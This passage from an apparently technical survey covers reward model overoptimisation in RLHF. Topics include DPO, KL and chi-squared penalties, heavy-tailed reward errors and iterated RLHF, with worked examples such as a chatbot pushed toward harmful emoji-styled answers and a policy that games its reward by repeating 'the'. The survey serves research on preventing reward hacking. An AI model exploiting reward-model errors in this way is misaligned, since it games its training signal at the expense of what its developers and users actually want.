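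In Aouad and colleagues' model, the average true reward levels off as the budget grows but does not fall, although they warn that a larger budget risks overoptimisation. The model's proxy reward is the expected true reward given all the labels, and optimising such a proxy harder cannot lower the true reward on average. Falls in true reward come from reward models that generalise wrongly from the labels, an error their model leaves out.

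### Testing the comparison law

The experiment used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Another language model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from a public chat dataset, which gave 300 pairs per prompt. Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons by adding more prompts. They then took 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, applied best-of-N or exponential reweighting with each proxy, and recorded the highest average gold score at any strength of optimisation. Finally, they fitted $a+b\,f(M)$ to these peaks for several functions $f$:

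| Proxy, labels and method | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt M$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, exact labels, best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy labels, best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy labels, best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B, exact labels, reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The entries are values of $R^2$, the share of the variation that the fit explains. Noise changed about a third of the labels.

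The peak clearly grows far more slowly than $\sqrt M$, but the evidence for $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$ is much weaker. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxies the two fits were statistically indistinguishable, and with noisy labels $\log M$ fit slightly better. For the larger proxies with exact labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit better. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the two functions are nearly linear transformations of each other, with a squared correlation of about 0.998, so data from this range can hardly distinguish them. A thousand times more data, or 300 million comparisons, would distinguish them, because $\sqrt{\log M}$ predicts a further gain equal to 85% of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, while $\log M$ predicts 111%.

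The fits concern the peak's height, not its location, so the rule for $K$ rests mainly on the theory. Best-of-8,192 reaches only 8.0 nats, so any peak beyond that would not be visible. On the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the gold scores were not quite Gaussian, because low scores were more spread out than high ones.

More importantly, these experiments involved no policy training. Selection and reweighting can only choose among answers sampled from the initial policy, while reinforcement learning can make answers common even if they would not appear in a pool of 8,192 samples. The wrong generalisations that make true reward fall may matter more in reinforcement learning.

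### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) show in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that overoptimization also affects direct preference methods such as DPO, which don't use a reward model to score new outputs during training. They trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of summaries, using seven strengths of the KL penalty. GPT-4 judged how often the resulting summaries beat human-written ones.

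The three losses compared differ in how they treat the margin $m$, the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. DPO uses $-\log\sigma(m)$, which keeps falling as the margin widens. SLiC uses $\max(0,1-m)$, which is zero once the margin reaches 1. IPO uses $(m-1)^2$, which rises again when the margin exceeds 1.

With all three losses, weakening the penalty first raised the win rate and then lowered it. Under a weak penalty, most 6.9-billion-parameter runs did best after training on a quarter of the data, then got worse as the KL divergence kept growing. IPO was the least affected, and with the largest model it showed little or no overoptimisation. The smallest model got worse almost immediately.

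This dependence on model size need not conflict with the 2022 finding that larger policies overoptimise about as much as smaller ones, because in a direct method the policy is also the implicit reward model. A larger policy therefore means a larger reward model, and larger reward models held up better in 2022.

Rafailov and colleagues fitted the curve $d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$ to the win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in $d$, the best-of-N form, fitted about as well. The rise and fall therefore also occurs with direct methods, but these fits give no particular reason to prefer the logarithmic form. *RePO* (2025), which introduces a direct method without a reference policy, fits the same curve with the average margin during training in place of $d$. With two adjustable coefficients, the curve can fit many patterns that rise and then fall, so a good fit is only weak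 evidence about the cause.

Answer length is one suspected cause of the rise and fall in true reward. Length explained more of an answer's implicit reward in small models and under tight KL budgets. But correcting for length during training did not remove the rise and fall, and may have made it worse. Rafailov and colleagues also found that, among models of the same size, the implicit reward model's accuracy did not help predict the win rate.

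One explanation for the problem is that the comparisons don't determine how much probability the policy gives to answers outside them. Suppose there are three possible answers, equally likely at the start, and the data contain one label preferring A to B and one preferring B to A. The DPO loss is lowest whenever A and B are equally likely. A policy that gives them 49.5% each therefore has the same loss as one that gives them 0.5% each and puts the remaining 99% on answer C, which nobody has judged.

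A toy problem with short sequences of three possible actions and a single comparison tested whether training moves probability to unfamiliar answers. All three methods shifted substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data, and the probability of even the preferred sequence often fell. Repeated DPO runs produced different policies. In ordinary RLHF, the policy has to sample an unfamiliar answer and get a high score for it before training makes it more common. A direct method trained on a fixed dataset can make the answer common even if nothing has scored it.

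## When a KL penalty limits the damage and when it fails

Developers add a KL penalty to keep the policy producing answers that the reward model can score accurately. In their experiments, Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had little effect beyond that of stopping training sooner. Whether that is enough depends on how rare the badly scored answers are in the reward model's training data and how large its errors on them can be.

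### Low average error and a bad optimal policy

Lukas Fluri and colleagues (ICML 2025) ask when an accurate reward model guarantees a good policy. They define the reward model's error as the average absolute difference between its scores and the true reward over a data distribution $D$, divided by the range of the true reward. They measure the policy by its *regret*, which is 0 for the best possible policy and 1 for the worst. They call $D$ safe if every policy that is optimal for a reward model with an error of at most $\epsilon$ has a regret below $L$.

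With a single prompt, a short argument shows how small $\epsilon$ has to be. Suppose the optimal policy for the learned reward writes answer $b$, whose true reward is below that of the best answer $a$ by at least $L$ times the range. The reward model must then score $b$ at least as high as $a$, so its errors on the two answers add up to at least $L$ times the range. Its average error is therefore at least $L$ times the probability of the rarer answer, and $D$ is safe whenever

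$$\epsilon\;<\;L\cdot\min_y D(y).$$

Fluri and colleagues prove a similar condition for tasks with many steps, and show that it cannot be loosened by more than a factor of $\sqrt2$. Any dataset that covers every answer is therefore safe if the reward model is accurate enough. But the condition is useless in practice, because the allowed error shrinks in proportion to the probability of the rarest answer. If that probability is $10^{-30}$, a regret limit of 0.5 requires an average error below $5\times10^{-31}$ of the reward range.

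For a fixed $\epsilon$, many realistic datasets are unsafe. A dataset is unsafe if some policy has a regret of at least $L$ and its answers have a total probability below $\epsilon$ in the data, because a reward model can then give these answers the top score while matching the true reward everywhere else.

Fluri and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that should refuse requests such as how to build a bomb. People can write a harmful answer in many styles, and some, such as replacing every space with a cat emoji, will be very rare in the data. Suppose one training answer in a million is a harmful answer in this style. A reward model that scores such answers just above refusals, and everything else correctly, has an average error of about one millionth. The optimal policy for this reward model still writes the harmful answer every time.

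Collecting different data may not help. If there are at least $1/\epsilon$ bad policies and no two share any answers, every possible dataset is unsafe. The probabilities of the policies' answers in the data add up to at most 1, so at least one policy's answers have a total probability of $\epsilon$ or less. For $\epsilon=1\%$, a hundred bad policies, each answering in a different harmful style, are enough.

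Without a penalty, a dataset $D$ is safe exactly when its probabilities satisfy a set of linear inequalities. A mixture of two safe datasets is therefore also safe. However, the coefficients depend on the true reward, so developers can't check the inequalities for a real chatbot.

### The same problem with a KL penalty

According to a regularised version of the theorem, if the data cover everything and the reward model's error is small enough, the trained policy has lower regret than the initial one, unless the initial policy was already optimal for the penalised true reward. This guarantee also fails for a fixed error. In their theorem about RLHF, Fluri and colleagues assume that the comparisons come from the initial policy, which is also the reference for the KL penalty. The data are still unsafe if, for every prompt, the initial policy writes some bad answer rarely enough.

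The formula for the tilted policy explains why. Suppose a bad answer has initial probability $p$ and all other answers score alike. To raise its probability to $q$, the reward model has to score it higher than the rest by

$$\Delta=\beta\left(\log\frac{1-p}{p}+\log\frac{q}{1-q}\right).$$

For $\beta=0.1$ and $q=99\%$, this gives:

| Initial probability of the bad answer | Lead in score needed | Contribution to the average score | Chance that 100,000 comparisons include it |
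|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9 | 0.009 | almost 100% |
| One in a million | 1.8 | 0.000002 | 18% |
| $10^{-30}$ | 7.4 | $7\times10^{-30}$ | $2\times10^{-25}$ |

As the answer gets rarer, the lead it needs grows only with the logarithm of $1/p$, but its contribution to the average shrinks almost in proportion to $p$. A stronger penalty raises the necessary lead in proportion to $\beta$, but the answer can still reach that lead if nothing in the data limits its score.

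### How far the worst case applies

Under these theorems, a dataset is unsafe if even one bad reward model fits it, however unlikely training is to produce that model. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that deep learning often does better than the worst case. They leave open how well their result explains real failures such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a chatbot to break its rules).

There are two reasons to expect better results in practice. First, a network computes all its scores with the same weights, so training on labels for plainly worded harmful answers probably also lowers the score of the emoji version. Second, the theorems assume that training finds the optimal policy, but policy gradient may never sample an answer with a probability of $10^{-30}$. The first reason is only partly reassuring, because in tests by Wu and colleagues, harmless rewording pushed some leading reward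 models below 50% accuracy.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the error for a particular policy instead of the worst one. A developer estimates the penalised objective from $n$ prompts with $K$ answers each. To limit noise, the developer clips each log-ratio in the KL penalty, $\ell=\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, to the range from $-\tau$ to $\tau$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ this estimate differs from the objective with the true reward and the exact penalty by at most

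$$\underbrace{(1+2\beta\tau)\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n}}+\sqrt{\tfrac{\log(4/\delta)}{2nK}}\right)}_{\text{sampling}}+\underbrace{\sqrt{1+\chi^2}\;e_{\text{train}}}_{\text{reward shift}}+\underbrace{\beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[(|\ell|-\tau)_+\big]}_{\text{KL clipping}}.$$

Here $e_{\text{train}}$ is the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training distribution, and $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence of the policy's prompts and answers from that distribution. The notation $(\cdot)_+$ means negative values count as zero. The reward-shift term comes from applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality to the reward model's error.

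With 10,000 prompts, four answers per prompt, $\beta=0.05$, $\tau=10$ and $\delta=5\%$, the sampling term is 0.044. If the developer uses the same prompts to pick the best of 20 checkpoints, the term rises to 0.060 under a second theorem.

The reward-shift term can be much larger. For best-of-N, if the reward model was trained on the initial policy's answers, the factor $\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$ equals $N/\sqrt{2N-1}$. With a training error of 0.1, the term is 0.29 for $N=16$. For $N=200$ it reaches 1, the whole range of the reward, although the policy's KL divergence from the initial policy is only 4.3 nats. When the prompts change as well as the answers, the factors for the two shifts can multiply.

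This bound agrees with the worst case of Fluri and colleagues. In the emoji example, the root-mean-square error is 0.001 and the policy that always writes the harmful answer has a factor of 1,000, so the bound again allows an error of 1. The bound also limits how much error a smaller change in the policy can cause. Developers can't compute the bound exactly, because $e_{\text{train}}$ depends on the true reward, which they can't learn directly from preference comparisons.

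The KL-clipping term does not shrink with more samples. Lowering the threshold $\tau$ reduces the noise but changes the objective more. Setting the derivative with respect to $\tau$ to zero shows that the bound is smallest when the share of clipped log-ratios equals twice the bracket in the sampling term. In the numerical example, that means clipping the most extreme 4.4%. Tang and colleagues treat this rule as a heuristic if developers set the threshold on the same data they use for the estimate.

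### Heavy-tailed errors

In the emoji example, a modest error does harm because the policy moves all the way to the mis-scored answer. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study errors so large that the policy hardly has to move. They write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, $r=r^*+X$. The distribution of $X$ is heavy-tailed if its tail probability $\bar F(t)=\Pr(X>t)$ eventually exceeds $e^{-at}$ for every $a>0$.

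Their main theorem says that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the initial policy and has a finite mean, some policies have an arbitrarily high expected proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. To prove it, set the mean to zero, pick a high threshold $t$, and scale up the probability of all rewards above $t$ until it totals $c/t$. Each of these rewards is at least $t$, so the expected reward rises by about $c$ or more. The cost is at most about

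$$\frac ct\log\frac{c/t}{\bar F(t)}\;\le\;\frac ct\log\frac1{\bar F(t)}$$

for $t>c$. With a heavy tail, $\log(1/\bar F(t))$ grows more slowly than any multiple of $t$, so the cost goes to zero as $t$ grows, while the gain stays at $c$ or above. Since $c$ can be any number, the gain has no limit.

The result also applies to language models. If the new policy multiplies the original policy's probability of each answer by a factor that depends only on the answer's reward, the KL divergence between the two policies equals the KL divergence between their reward distributions.

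Suppose the error has tail probability $t^{-3}$ for $t\ge1$. Its variance is only 0.75. The table shows what happens when a policy moves some probability onto errors above a threshold:

| Threshold | Initial probability above it | New probability above it | KL (nats) | Rise in the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10^{-9}$ | 1% | 0.15 | 15 |
| 1,000,000 | $10^{-18}$ | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 15 |
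| 1,000,000 | $10^{-18}$ | 1% | 0.36 | 15,000 |

If the error were Gaussian with the same variance, a KL divergence of 0.15 nats could raise the mean by at most 0.48. In the heavy-tailed case, no KL coefficient $\beta$ helps, because the penalised objective has no maximum and the normalising constant $Z$ of the tilted policy is infinite.

The true reward barely changes at such small divergences, as long as its tails are light. If the true reward lies between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in its average to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, which is 0.012 for the table's second row. The policy earns unlimited proxy reward but is no better than before. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

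The same inequality shows that the policy can't be much worse on average either. This protection disappears when the true reward has a heavy lower tail, meaning that a few answers can be disastrous. The theorem then applies to the negative of the true reward, so a policy with almost no KL divergence can have an arbitrarily low average true reward.

Heavy-tailed errors also cause a method with no KL penalty to fail, one that accepts only answers whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold $t$. An answer with true reward $v$ passes if its error exceeds $t-v$. With the tail $t^{-3}$ and a threshold of 1,000, one more point of true reward makes an answer only 1.003 times as likely to pass, so the accepted answers are hardly better than average. With a standard Gaussian error and a threshold of 10, by contrast, raising the true reward from 0 to 1 makes an answer about 15,000 times as likely to pass.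 Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward of accepted answers returns to its initial value as $t$ grows.

### Light-tailed errors and independence

When the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, weakening the KL penalty is harmless. If the true reward has no upper limit, its average under the tilted policy grows without limit as $\beta$ goes to zero. The proof by Kwa and colleagues splits the answers at the median proxy reward, but independence allows a shorter argument. The weight of an answer in the tilted policy factorises:

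$$e^{r/\beta}=e^{r^*/\beta}\,e^{X/\beta}.$$

The true reward and the error therefore stay independent under the tilted policy, and the distribution of the true reward is the initial one reweighted by $e^{r^*/\beta}$. For any level $c$, going from the initial to the tilted policy multiplies the odds of a true reward below $c$ against one above $c+1$ by at most $e^{-1/\beta}$. These odds go to zero as $\beta$ does, so the average eventually exceeds any $c$. (For the tilted policy to exist at every $\beta$, the tails must be lighter than any exponential, which is a stronger condition than merely not being heavy.)

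By the same argument, for a given $\beta$, the tilted policy gets exactly as much true reward as it would if the reward model made no errors. The errors only raise the KL divergence, because the policy also shifts towards answers that the reward model scores too highly.

Real reward models do not satisfy the independence assumption. If they did, and their errors were light-tailed, the true reward could not have risen and then fallen as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues think that the errors in those experiments depended on the quality of the answers, though they can't rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors.

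If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, selecting harder raises the average true reward without limit. It may not if the error is light-tailed and merely averages zero at every level of true reward. For example, suppose the true reward is a standard Gaussian, and the error is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 4 when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. When the threshold $t$ is high, nearly all answers with a proxy reward above $t$ are mediocre ones with large errors. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of their average true reward as 0. The correct limit is 1, because within the mediocre range a higher true reward still makes an answer much more likely to pass the threshold. Under either limit, the average true reward stays bounded as selection gets harder.

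Kwa and colleagues confirmed the main pattern in simulations. They drew true rewards and independent errors from various distributions and applied best-of-N with up to 65,536 samples. With Gaussian errors, the true reward kept rising. With moderately heavy-tailed errors, it rose at first, but in five of six cases it began to decline between 100 and 1,000 samples. With errors from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that it has no finite mean, selection never noticeably improved the true reward.

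### Can training find these policies?

The theorems show that bad policies exist close to the initial one, but they don't show that training reaches them. In the first row of the table above, errors over 1,000 have a probability of one in a billion under the initial policy, so a policy gradient method would need around a billion samples to encounter one. High scores are much easier to reach if the policy can approach them in small steps.

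Kwa and colleagues built such a case by training Pythia-1B with PPO. They treated an ordinary reward model's scores as the true reward and added a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. An adaptive penalty steered the KL divergence towards a fixed target. Midway through training, the text was still reasonable but used "the" unusually often. Later the policy wrote answers that were mostly that word, and the proxy reward passed one billion. The experiment shows that the failure can happen despite a KL penalty, but the error was artificial, and clipping the rewards would have prevented the failure.

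Kwa and colleagues suspect that a fixed KL target is a particularly bad choice when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. At a given KL, the policy can raise its proxy reward by making its rare extreme answers more extreme, and it loses little proxy reward if its other answers get worse.

### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for heavy-tailed scores, an OpenAssistant model built on Pythia-1.4B and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the OpenAssistant model's scores were approximately Gaussian. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. On 16,000 texts written by a Llama 2 chat model, which are closer to what a policy would write, Starling's scores looked approximately Gaussian.

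These samples say little about answers rarer than about one in ten thousand. Kwa and colleagues therefore also ran an adversarial search, which repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. The best sequence they found scored 2.24, and its log-probability under the Llama model was −1,340. Suppose a policy writes this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the Llama model. Its KL divergence is

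$$0.01\times(\log0.01+1{,}339.7)=13.35\text{ nats}.$$

The paper puts the gain in average reward at about 0.026, but its stated inputs, $0.01\times(2.2377-0.3329)$, give 0.019. The printed figure comes from adding the two scores instead of subtracting them. Either gain is tiny for a KL divergence of 13 nats. With the same divergence, a policy could instead write only the best 1.6 in a million of the Llama model's answers.

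The search is weaker evidence than this comparison suggests. A log-probability of −1,340 over the sequence's 133 tokens means an average probability of about one in 24,000 per token, which is close to picking tokens at random. Because the search looked for high scores rather than likely text, it could easily have missed a fluent answer with an inflated score and a far lower KL penalty. Light-tailed scores also don't prove that the errors are light-tailed, although Kwa and colleagues consider heavy-tailed errors unlikely in that case.

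No real reward model is strictly heavy-tailed, because a model with a limited context length can receive only finitely many texts, so its scores have a maximum. The theorem still describes the behaviour well if that maximum is very high. If the error in the example can't exceed 10, Pinsker's inequality limits the gain to about 2.5 at 0.15 nats and about 0.11 at 0.0003 nats. A bound on the scores therefore rules out unlimited gains, but it doesn't help in the emoji example, where the scores were already bounded.

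### Chi-squared penalties

The reward-shift bound limits the gain in expected reward to the standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, which suggests penalising the chi-squared divergence directly. Moving 1% of the probability onto errors above 1,000 produces a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats, but a chi-squared divergence of 100,000. If the chi-squared divergence is kept to at most 1, the error in the example can add no more than 0.87 to the mean.

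This protection requires the error to have finite variance. An error with tail probability $t^{-1.5}$ has a finite mean but infinite variance. Putting probability $c/t$ on errors above $t$ then gives a chi-squared divergence of about $c^2/\sqrt t$, which goes to zero as $t$ grows, so a chi-squared penalty fails in the same way as a KL penalty.

*Correlated Proxies* turns the same inequality into a guarantee about the true reward. Let $\rho>0$ be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the initial policy, $\sigma$ and $\sigma_*$ their standard deviations, and $\Delta r$ and $\Delta r^*$ the changes in their averages. Then

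$$\frac{\Delta r^*}{\sigma_*}\;\ge\;\frac1\rho\left(\frac{\Delta r}{\sigma}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

To prove this, we standardise both rewards and subtract $\rho$ times the true reward from the proxy. Under the initial policy, the difference has mean zero and variance $1-\rho^2$. Its average under the new policy is therefore at most $\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\chi^2}$, and rearranging gives the result.

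The guarantee is positive only if the proxy reward rises enough relative to the policy's $\chi^2$ divergence from the reference policy. With a correlation of 0.8, the rise must exceed $0.6\sqrt{\chi^2}$ standard deviations, and no policy can achieve a rise of more than $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ standard deviations. The paper also constructs problems in which a better policy exists but the guarantee can never be positive.

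Differences between prompts can cause this, because they add to $\sigma$ but the policy can't exploit them. If three quarters of the proxy's variance lies between prompts, as with the gold model of Razin and colleagues, the policy can gain at most $0.5\sqrt{\chi^2}$ standard deviations, and the guarantee holds only if the correlation exceeds 0.87. Subtracting each reward's average for the prompt avoids this loss.

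The optimal policy under a chi-squared penalty with coefficient $\lambda$ shows why it is more cautious than the tilted policy. It reweights answers in proportion to a straight line instead of an exponential:

$$\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}=\max\left(0,\;1+\frac{r(y)-c}{2\lambda}\right),$$

where $c$ makes the probabilities sum to one. As long as no weight reaches zero, $c$ is the initial expected reward, and the true reward changes by $\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(r^*,r)/(2\lambda)$. That is positive whenever the two rewards correlate positively under the initial policy. Under a KL penalty, the covariance that matters is the one under the current policy, and it can turn negative.

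The earlier reward model gives 1 to the good half of the answers and 0 to the bad half, except for one bad answer in a thousand, which scores 5. Under a KL penalty, the share of good answers is at most 71%, reached at $\beta=0.9$, and falls to 24% at $\beta=0.5$. With a chi-squared penalty of $\lambda=0.25$, 99.5% of the answers are good. $\lambda$ has to fall about 125-fold, to 0.002, before the high-scoring bad answers make up half of the total.

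Experiments in *Correlated Proxies* found a similar tolerance in RLHF. The policy was a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, the proxy reward model had only 70 million, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold score. The initial policy scored 16.37, and training without any penalty lowered this to 9.16. The table gives the median gold score over five runs:

| Penalty coefficient | Chi-squared | KL |
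|---|---|---|
| 0.0008 | 16.94 | 8.84 |
| 0.0025 | 16.84 | 14.22 |
| 0.008 | 16.71 | 12.73 |
| 0.025 | 16.59 | 16.81 |
| 0.08 | 16.43 | 16.52 |
| 0.25 | 16.22 | 16.33 |

In these experiments on small models, the chi-squared penalty gave small improvements over the initial policy across a hundredfold range of coefficients, while the KL penalty did so at only two of the values tested. At their best settings, the two penalties had similar median results, but the KL penalty was less reliable. When GPT-4o-mini compared the answers with those of the initial policy, the chi-squared runs won between 52% and 54% of the time, while one of the five KL runs won only 12%.

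Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) show in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that DPO's KL penalty is too weak to prevent overfitting to the comparisons. They propose χPO, a one-line change to DPO that adds half the chi-squared divergence to the KL penalty. This changes the implicit reward from $\beta\log w$ to $\beta(\log w+w)$, where $w=\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For example, if $\beta=0.1$ and an answer's implicit reward is one point higher than that of an answer whose probability stays the same, the higher-reward answer becomes about 9 times as likely as it was under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, compared with 22,000 times under DPO.

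In return, χPO has a guarantee based on *single-policy concentrability*, which means the data need to cover only the good policy used for comparison, not every policy that training might reach. If the data cover no good policy well, the guarantee does not ensure a good result.

### What the stronger penalty costs

A chi-squared penalty holds back good answers as much as bad ones. If the initial policy writes an answer once in a million samples, limiting the chi-squared divergence to 100 keeps that answer's probability to about 1% at most, even if it is the best possible answer. A KL limit of 6.2 nats would allow 50%. Chi-squared penalties therefore suit training that makes common behaviour more consistent, but are a poor fit for training meant to teach something new.

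Chi-squared penalties are also very sensitive to small changes in token probabilities when answers are long. If each token's probability rises by about 7%, a 200-token answer becomes roughly 500,000 times as likely. KL averages log-ratios, and the log-ratio for this answer is only 13. Chi-squared averages the ratio itself, so a few such answers can dominate the estimate and make training unstable.

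In its experiments outside language models, *Correlated Proxies* had to clip the penalty and leave out the most extreme 1% of values at each end when estimating the divergence. Without clipping, training broke down with numerical errors. Clipping limits the penalty for any single action, however unfamiliar, so the guarantee no longer strictly holds.

The choice of which distributions the penalty compares matters even more for systems that act over many steps. A chatbot's answer is the sequence of its tokens, so adding up the KL divergence token by token gives the divergence between whole answers. This does not hold for an agent whose actions change its surroundings in unpredictable ways. A slight change in each action can lead to situations the initial policy almost never met, and *Correlated Proxies* proves that no penalty on the action probabilities alone can guarantee an improvement in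 the true reward.

An alternative to penalising changes in action probabilities is to penalise changes in the *occupancy measure*, which records how often the policy meets each situation and what it does there. In a simulation of insulin dosing, the proxy reward put the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health. Training without a penalty lowered the true reward, in thousands, from the initial policy's −72.6 to −599. Penalising changes in action probabilities gave −74.8 with chi-squared and −73.4 with KL, so neither improved on the initial policy. Penalising changes in the occupancy measure gave −47.6 and −48.9 respectively. The choice of what to penalise mattered much more here than the choice between KL and chi-squared. Penalising the occupancy measure requires training an additional network alongside the policy, because nobody can calculate the measure directly.

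## Keeping the reward model accurate as the policy changes

Developers can update the reward model during training so that it can accurately score the answers the policy now produces, instead of using a penalty to keep the policy near familiar answers. This gives the policy more room to improve, but the reward it is trained to maximize changes while it is learning.

### New labels in every round

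The most direct method is *iterated RLHF*. In each round, the current policy writes pairs of answers, labellers choose between them, developers retrain the reward model, and reinforcement learning produces the next policy. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) proposed this for chat assistants so that the best available policy would supply answers at the top of the score range, where the reward model was poorly calibrated. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that teams using the method typically run a round every week. For Llama 2, Meta kept its original 1.5 million open-source pairs in the training data throughout the rounds.

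*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested what should carry over from one round of RLHF to the next. The policy had 410 million parameters, most of the proxy reward models had 70 million, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied the labels. Each of the four rounds added labels for 1,000 prompts and ran 6,000 steps of PPO with a very weak KL penalty.

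| What carries over | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Newest only, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or all of them | Using all labels gave the highest gold scores, especially between 50 and 200 nats |
| Reward models | Newest only, or a combination of all rounds' models | Little difference at 70 million parameters; at 160 million, some combinations came close to using all labels |
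| Starting policy | Initial policy, latest policy, or a blend of their weights | The initial policy was the most reliable start, and the latest policy the worst |

In the first round, the gold score fell below zero beyond about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even beyond that point, regardless of how the labels were combined. Most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimisation always remained.

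Using all labels also increases the amount of training data, from 1,000 pairs in the first round to 4,000 by the fourth. Wolf and colleagues did not compare this with 4,000 pairs from the initial policy, so part of the advantage may come from the larger dataset. The runs that used only the newest labels are better evidence that the source of the answers matters, because they trained on the same number of pairs in every round and still improved greatly on the first round.

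Starting each round from the latest policy failed because long optimisation had made the policy's answers increasingly similar. Its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. New labels can do little to speed up RLHF once a policy has narrowed this far, because labellers are comparing nearly identical answers and the reward model has few differences to score. Blending the weights of the old and new policies worked better but could not recover the most overoptimised runs.

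Restarting from the initial policy avoids this but discards the previous round's reinforcement learning. Four rounds took about 35 hours on one A100 processor, and scoring the results with the gold model took another 18. Collecting labels from people would make every round slower and more expensive.

Fresh labels should also speed up learning while the policy's answers still vary, because training the reward model on pairs of the policy's current answers spreads out their scores. Wolf and colleagues did not measure reward variance, so their experiment does not test this.

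### Whether retraining settles down

Ideally, repeated retraining leads to a reward model that further retraining would not change. Wolf and colleagues point out that the standard convergence theorem requires small changes in the reward model to cause only small changes in the policy's outputs. Reinforcement learning often violates this condition.

The explanations of the sky show what can go wrong. As before, the true reward of an answer with $k$ everyday comparisons is $2k-k^2/2$, and $k$ has a Gaussian distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 under the initial policy. The reward model can fit only a straight line. If it learns from a policy with mean $m$, the best line has slope $2-m$. Tilting the initial policy with $\beta=0.2$ then gives the next policy a mean of

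$$1+\frac{0.25}{0.2}\,(2-m)=1+1.25\,(2-m).$$

If $m$ is 0.1 too high, the next mean is 0.125 too low, so the errors grow and alternate in sign. Fitting one line to the pairs from all rounds replaces $m$ with the average of the means so far. A third option is to continue from the latest policy and use it as the new KL reference. The next mean is then $m+1.25(2-m)$. The table shows the average number of everyday comparisons after each round, with the gain in true reward over the initial policy in brackets.

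| Round | Restart, newest labels | Restart, all labels | Continue, newest labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 (+0.47) | 2.25 (+0.47) | 2.25 (+0.47) |
| 2 | 0.69 (−0.36) | 1.47 (+0.36) | 1.94 (+0.50) |
| 3 | 2.64 (+0.29) | 1.53 (+0.39) | 2.02 (+0.50) |
| 4 | 0.20 (−1.12) | 1.55 (+0.40) | 2.00 (+0.50) |

Keeping old labels damps the swings. With only the newest labels, a restarting policy settles down only if $\beta$ is above 0.25. Continuing from the latest policy works best in this example, whereas Wolf and colleagues found the opposite. The results differ because the example's Gaussian policy never loses its spread. The swings also depend on the reward model being unable to fit a curve. In the experiments, restarted policies generally improved from round to round instead of swinging.

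Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, trace a related failure to something ordinary policy gradients leave out: the policy's outputs determine what the next reward model learns. If the reward model learns by squared error, a policy that took this into account would maximise

$$\tilde r(y)=r(y)-c(y)\,\big(r(y)-r^*(y)\big),$$

where $r^*$ is the true reward and $c(y)$ measures how strongly training on answer $y$ changes the policy's average score. When $c(y)$ is positive, the correction lowers the reward for overrated answers and raises it for underrated ones. When $c(y)=1$, it gives exactly the true reward.

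Gauthier and colleagues argue that without the correction, the policy exploits the reward model's errors and retraining can reinforce them. Accurate labels on bad answers would normally lower those answers' scores, so retraining reinforces the errors only if something keeps the reward model from learning from those labels. In their small-scale tests, the failure was especially likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true reward. They add an approximate version of the correction to the policy's objective and report that it prevented the failure in simulations and in training Llama-3.2-1B.

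Replacing the reward model can also disrupt PPO by shifting the scores. Because each prompt's scores contain an arbitrary constant, a new reward model may score every answer to a prompt two points higher than the old one did. PPO's value function still predicts the old scores, so all the answers look better than expected until it adapts. RLOO and GRPO compute their baselines from the new scores, so the shift cancels. A change in the *spread* of the scores does not cancel under RLOO, and it also alters the effective strength of the KL penalty.

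### Reweighting the old labels

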